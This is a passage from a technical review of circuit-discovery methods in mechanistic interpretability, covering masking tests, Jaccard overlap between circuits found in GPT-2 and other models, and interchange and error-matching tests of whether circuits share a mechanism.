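Masking can also create evidence that the model didn't use. Camburu and colleagues give the example "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." Their model connects each "amazing" to the nearest aspect, so only the first affects the rating for taste. But if a researcher keeps only "Tastes" and the second "amazing", the model connects those two and gives the same rating. The pair passes the test for sufficiency even though the second "amazing" didn't affect the original rating. The Shapley values are more accurate in this case, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

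The check is most informative when a model's columns depend on each other. In the exam example, the pass and any five right answers were both sufficient reasons. The model still admits the student if the researcher masks the ten answers and leaves the pass, but not if the researcher masks the pass and leaves the answers. The redundancy is therefore in the data, not the model. Like other masking tests, this one uses an unrealistic input, here a student with ten right answers and no pass, which a neural network trained only on real students might handle badly.

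## Overlap and shared mechanism in circuits

Two circuits for the same task may share few edges, and so have a low J, because the model does the task in two different ways, because it has several interchangeable routes for one computation, or because each search kept a different part of one large computation. A low J therefore doesn't identify the mechanism, and experiments on very small networks show that a high J doesn't either.

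In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activity, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. Two researchers could therefore select the same circuit, giving a J of 1, and still disagree about how it computes XOR.

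Larger networks had many more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count included only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

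These counts probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. A circuit with an unnecessary edge counts separately from the same circuit without it, and XOR is easy to match because it has only four possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues point out that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the model's behaviour and helps them control it. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing one component, because the model may have another way to produce that behaviour.

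### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, so Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for alternatives by adding an overlap penalty to DiscoGP. Each edge e has a trainable number lₑ, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. This value is roughly the probability that the edge is switched on. The search works as follows:

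1. Train a first mask with three goals: the selected edges should do the task alone, the remaining edges should fail at it, and the mask should select few edges. Call the selected set R.
2. Train a second mask with the same goals and one more term in the loss, (1/n) × Σ σ(lₑ), where the sum covers only the edges in R.
3. Repeat to find more subgraphs, each time penalising edges that earlier runs selected.

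The penalty on the total number of edges has the same form but sums over the whole graph. If λₛ is the weight on that penalty and λₒ the weight on overlap, switching on an edge in R adds λₛ + λₒ to the total penalty, while switching on any other edge adds λₛ. The second mask therefore keeps an edge from R only if the edge helps enough to offset the larger penalty.

This search produced the two subgraphs described earlier for the task of naming the recipient. Both get every prompt right, but they share only 96 edges. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.041, compared with 0.019 expected by chance.

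The result resembles the earlier example of a network with two interchangeable nodes, except that deleting one of those nodes left the other working. In GPT-2, deleting the first subgraph leaves 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, but accuracy falls to 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Deleting the second subgraph has the same effect. So either the 96 shared edges are crucial to both subgraphs, or the other remaining edges interfere with the answer. The search makes this result more likely because it trains the remaining edges to fail.

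Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times on each task. On the naming task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one subgraph, and 11 of those (0.15%) appeared in all 20. When they dropped the penalty and varied only the random seed, the share was 0.30% (20 of 6,560). They conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core.

However, this ratio can't rise as runs are added, because a new run can't add edges to the intersection or remove them from the union. The subgraphs also overlap far more than they would by chance. Twenty random subgraphs of about 930 edges would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real ones. The 11 common edges alone were enough to get over 90% of prompts right.

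With only three of those 11 edges, the model gets 86.7% of prompts right. These three edges form a chain from the input to the first feed-forward layer, then to a late attention head, then to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. The edges can't matter only as a chain, because then removing one would lower accuracy as much as removing two.

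When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, they found no subgraph with an accuracy above 80%. They found accurate ones only after separating the prompts by the order of the names. They conclude that the model doesn't need any particular edge for the task. But separating the prompts may change the task, because the answer is always the first name in the sentence in one group and always the second in the other. A subgraph could therefore succeed by copying the name in a fixed position, without identifying the recipient.

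Their theoretical explanation for the many subgraphs is that different sets of edges can add up to the same result. Suppose each of 30 edges adds a little to the score of the right answer. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten of them. If the totals range from 0 to 10, and a difference of 0.01 is negligible, there are only 1,000 distinguishable totals, so each corresponds to 30,000 choices on average. GPT-2 has over a thousand times as many edges. If this explanation is right, the full model adds up all the contributions at once, and none of the subsets is the whole mechanism.

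A subgraph that works alone may also differ from what the model normally does. The search adjusts 32,491 switches until the remaining edges give the right answers with everything else set to zero, which never happens in normal use. Chen and colleagues correctly argue that their subgraphs are active in normal use, unlike backup components that start working only after damage, but every other edge is active then too. The random-weights control described earlier would help here. If the search also found accurate subgraphs in an untrained copy of GPT-2, their accuracy would show the power of the search rather than how GPT-2 works.

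The standard a circuit must meet also affects how similar circuits are. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with different random seeds on the naming task. The lowest J between two circuits was 0.064 when they trained the masks only to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they trained the masks to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. For completing Python documentation, the lowest values were 0.109 and 0.344.

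The researchers suggest that the stricter standard makes circuits look stable by keeping edges that affect the output but aren't needed for the task. Another possibility is that the looser standard admits circuits that reach the right answer in ways the model doesn't. Even under the stricter standard, some pairs of circuits share only about half their edges.

### Different edges, same behaviour

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* directly tests whether circuits with different edges behave differently. It compares the 75 ACDC circuits for the copying task described earlier. These circuits cover five groups of words in each model, with three samples per group. The task requires the same computation whether the words are rare or common.

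The average J ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest for circuits from the same group, and from 0.763 to 0.366 for circuits from different groups. The type of word had a statistically reliable but small effect. A researcher with only one circuit per group would have seen a J of 0.37 in the largest model, and could easily have concluded that the model handles rare and common words differently.

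To check this, the researchers ran every circuit on the other groups' prompts. On average, a circuit was only two or three percentage points more accurate on its own prompts than on the others. The gap was larger in the 1.4B model, where circuits for the two more common groups got 72% of the rarer groups' prompts right, compared with about 83% for the rarer groups' own circuits. There was no loss when the rarer groups' circuits were run on the more common groups' prompts. The researchers attribute the difference to size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges.

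They also tested what the differing edges contribute by starting with the edges common to all five groups' circuits, adding edges from one group's circuit, and measuring the gain in accuracy. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 76 points on that group's prompts and by 73 points on the other groups' prompts. Across the five models, the gain on other groups' prompts was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the group's own.

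The paper describes the added edges as specific to one group, but in every model the gain from adding them equals the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit. Elsewhere, the paper attributes almost none of this gap to edges found in only one group. The researchers therefore seem to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including those shared with some other groups. If so, this experiment is mostly another test of whether whole circuits transfer.

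The result is clearer for edges shared by most groups. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five circuits closed at least 99% of the gap. Edges found in only one group seem to be mostly noise, since about 90% of them appeared in just one of the three samples.

Good transfer would mean little if these tests couldn't detect a real difference in mechanism. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicates which to use. One rule is to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. The other is to ignore the rest of the context and look up the given token in a memorised table.

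Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised table, and removing the feed-forward parts of those layers did the opposite. The researchers therefore knew that these six models had two mechanisms before they looked for any circuits.

| Circuits compared | Average J | Accuracy on the other circuit's prompts |
|---|---|---|
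| Same rule, different samples | 0.79 | 99.9% |
| Different rules | 0.21 | 57.7% |

Set sizes alone would give a J of 0.14. The two rules depend on largely separate parts of the network, so the control shows that the transfer test can detect a large difference, but not that it would detect a subtle one.

No general cut-off for J can identify a shared mechanism. After adjustment for chance, circuits for the two different rules have a J of about 0.08. Chen and colleagues' two subgraphs for a single task have a J of only 0.02, although they deliberately reduced the overlap in their search.

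The researchers repeated the main transfer tests on 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement and again found low specialisation. They did find one effect of word frequency on the copying task. The models reach the right answer later for rare words, about 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. So even when circuits are interchangeable in transfer tests, the timing of the computation may differ.

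### Thousands of settings for one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) changed the search settings instead of the inputs and reached a less reassuring conclusion. It used GPT-2 small and the naming task, and varied seven choices, including the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the sample of prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen standard. The median J between pairs of these circuits was 0.04.

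Much of this low overlap comes from differences in size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't have a J above 0.001. The published counts for each size imply that about 47% of all pairs can't have a J above 0.04. The median would therefore be close to 0.04 even if the smaller circuit in each of those pairs lay wholly inside the larger one.

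Mahale also converted each circuit into a statement that a company might file under the EU AI Act, such as "the behaviour depends on many components, mostly in early layers". Two circuits picked at random from those the searches found led to different statements 73% of the time. This flip rate fell to 27% when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size. The rate for random circuits of the same size was 42%, so the circuits found by the searches were more consistent than chance.

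However, the 27% flip rate at fixed size includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all produce the same statement. Without them, the rate is about 45%. Size differences therefore inflate the original 73%, but the 27% understates how often the statement flips for the sparse circuits that people usually want. A statement about which layers contain the most components is also only a rough description of a mechanism.

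Mahale's main evidence against a shared mechanism is Cohen's kappa, which measures whether two circuits are right and wrong on the same prompts more often than their accuracies would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but κ was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. At each circuit size, κ was between 0.016 and 0.047, while average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%.

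A low κ is not very informative at either end of that range. Circuits that are 51% accurate barely beat a coin toss between the two names, so a lack of agreement between them is no evidence that working circuits use different mechanisms.

Two circuits that are 95% accurate each make five errors per 100 prompts, and would agree on 90.5% of prompts by chance. If they share no errors, they agree on 90% and κ is −0.05. If they share one error, they agree on 92% and κ is 0.16, and if they share two, κ is 0.37. So κ depends on a few prompts. An average over many pairs can still show that circuits make different errors, but these may not be errors that the model makes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports only 225 errors by GPT-2 small on 26,000 prompts for this task, or 0.9%. If that rate is typical, most errors by a circuit with 95% accuracy come from the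 edges it leaves out. Two circuits could therefore share the main computation and still fail on different prompts.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a κ near zero for pairs of circuits from the same word group, although those circuits worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. For pairs from different groups, κ was higher, at 0.15 to 0.27. One would expect the opposite if κ measured shared mechanism. The reason may be that circuits from the same group came from different samples, with different test prompts.

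The same problem could affect Mahale's result, which uses the same measures of agreement. There were five samples of prompts and two versions of the prompt, so two randomly chosen circuits usually come from different test sets. If the calculation paired the first prompt in one set with the first in another, κ would be near zero regardless of what the circuits did. A fair test would run every circuit on the same prompts and include only circuits that do the task well.

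The two studies are compatible because one compared working circuits from a single method, while the other compared circuits from many settings, including circuits that barely did the task. Mahale's experiment also covers only one model and one task. Even so, two analysts with reasonable settings could file different statements about the same model.

### Transfer in one direction

Even working circuits for a single task don't always transfer between variants of that task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares circuits for variants of four tasks in three models, with each circuit containing 5% of the model's edges. The researchers counted a transfer as a failure if a circuit was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

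| Transfer between variants | Pairs | Median J |
|---|---|---|
| Works in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| Works in one direction only | 86 | 0.55 |
| Fails in both directions | 7 | 0.45 |

J is nearly the same for the first two rows, and it couldn't show which direction fails, because it is the same in both directions. In one task, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what is in one of them. The researchers used questions about the first object to find a circuit in the model Qwen2.5. On a faithfulness scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than an empty circuit, this circuit scores 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. J between the circuits for the first and eighth objects is 0.41, far above the 0.03 expected by chance.

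One-way transfer could mean that one variant needs everything the other needs plus something else, or that the variants use different mechanisms that share some parts. A researcher can test the first explanation by adding the edges that the failing circuit lacks, a few at a time. If a small addition restores the circuit's performance without harming performance on the original variant, the first explanation becomes more likely.

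Two tasks may use different mechanisms even if each task's circuit also works on the other task. The same study found a single circuit in Llama 3.1 for a mixture of arithmetic questions and questions about objects in boxes. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the two tasks appear to need different mechanisms.

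The mixed circuit worked on both tasks because it contained parts of both single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both of those circuits, 55% only in the boxes circuit, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit has a J of 0.71 with the boxes circuit and 0.27 with the arithmetic circuit. Yet it is exactly as faithful on arithmetic as the arithmetic circuit is. To detect such a mixture, a researcher can find a separate circuit for each group of prompts and test it on the other groups.

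### Swapping internal states and comparing errors

An interchange intervention is a form of patching that tests what a model's internal activity represents, by checking whether the answer changes as the proposed mechanism predicts.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this test to its word groups. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt into another prompt, then checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time. At the layer where copying worked best, success rates for prompts from the same group and prompts from different groups differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

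The researchers conclude that the models' representations of rare and common words are interchangeable. But in three of the five models, the best layer was the last one, where the internal state already contains the answer. Copying that state would transfer the answer even if the model had computed it differently for rare and common words. The result therefore shows that the model stores its answers in a common form, but not that it computes them in the same way.

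A stronger test would swap the output of an earlier component. In the usual account of copying, one attention head records which word came before each word, and a later head uses that record to find the word to copy. If rare and common words share this mechanism, swapping the first head's record between the two groups should redirect the second head to the position the record indicates.

Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on their small network and found 159 ways to map one or the other onto it that passed every interchange intervention. The test can rule out an algorithm that makes wrong predictions, but it can't distinguish between algorithms that make the same predictions.

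Another test is to compare errors, because two mechanisms that both solve a task may fail in different ways. Zhang and colleagues checked whether four circuits for the naming task in GPT-2, one found by hand and the others by ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, reproduce the model's errors. With mean ablation, the circuits matched GPT-2 on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. There are only two possible names, so the circuits usually gave the right answer where GPT-2 gave the wrong one.

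A circuit can agree with the model on almost every prompt and still reproduce none of its errors. If GPT-2 is wrong on 0.9% of prompts, a circuit that always gives the right answer agrees with it on the other 99.1%. A comparison of two circuits should therefore report agreement on the model's errors separately.

The errors a circuit fails to reproduce can also reveal parts missing from it. Zhang and colleagues added 63 omitted components to the circuit found by hand, each an attention head at a particular position in the prompt. The share of GPT-2's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while its agreement with GPT-2 on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of a similar kind did worse, so the omitted heads seem to influence GPT-2's errors.

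Reproducing a model's errors doesn't prove that a circuit shares its mechanism, especially when there are only two possible answers. In a related experiment with ACDC's circuit, the researchers improved its agreement with the model on errors by changing the values that replace the ablated activity. But shifting the circuit's scores towards the wrong name improved agreement at least as much, even though such a shift doesn't explain any of the errors.

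Matching errors are better evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. In a task about Python documentation with 14 possible answers, an EAP-IG circuit gave the model's exact wrong answer 69% of the time, while random guessing would match it about 7% of the time. This test needs prompts that the model gets wrong. GPT-2 made no errors on Chen and colleagues' prompts for the naming task, so comparing their two subgraphs this way would require harder prompts.
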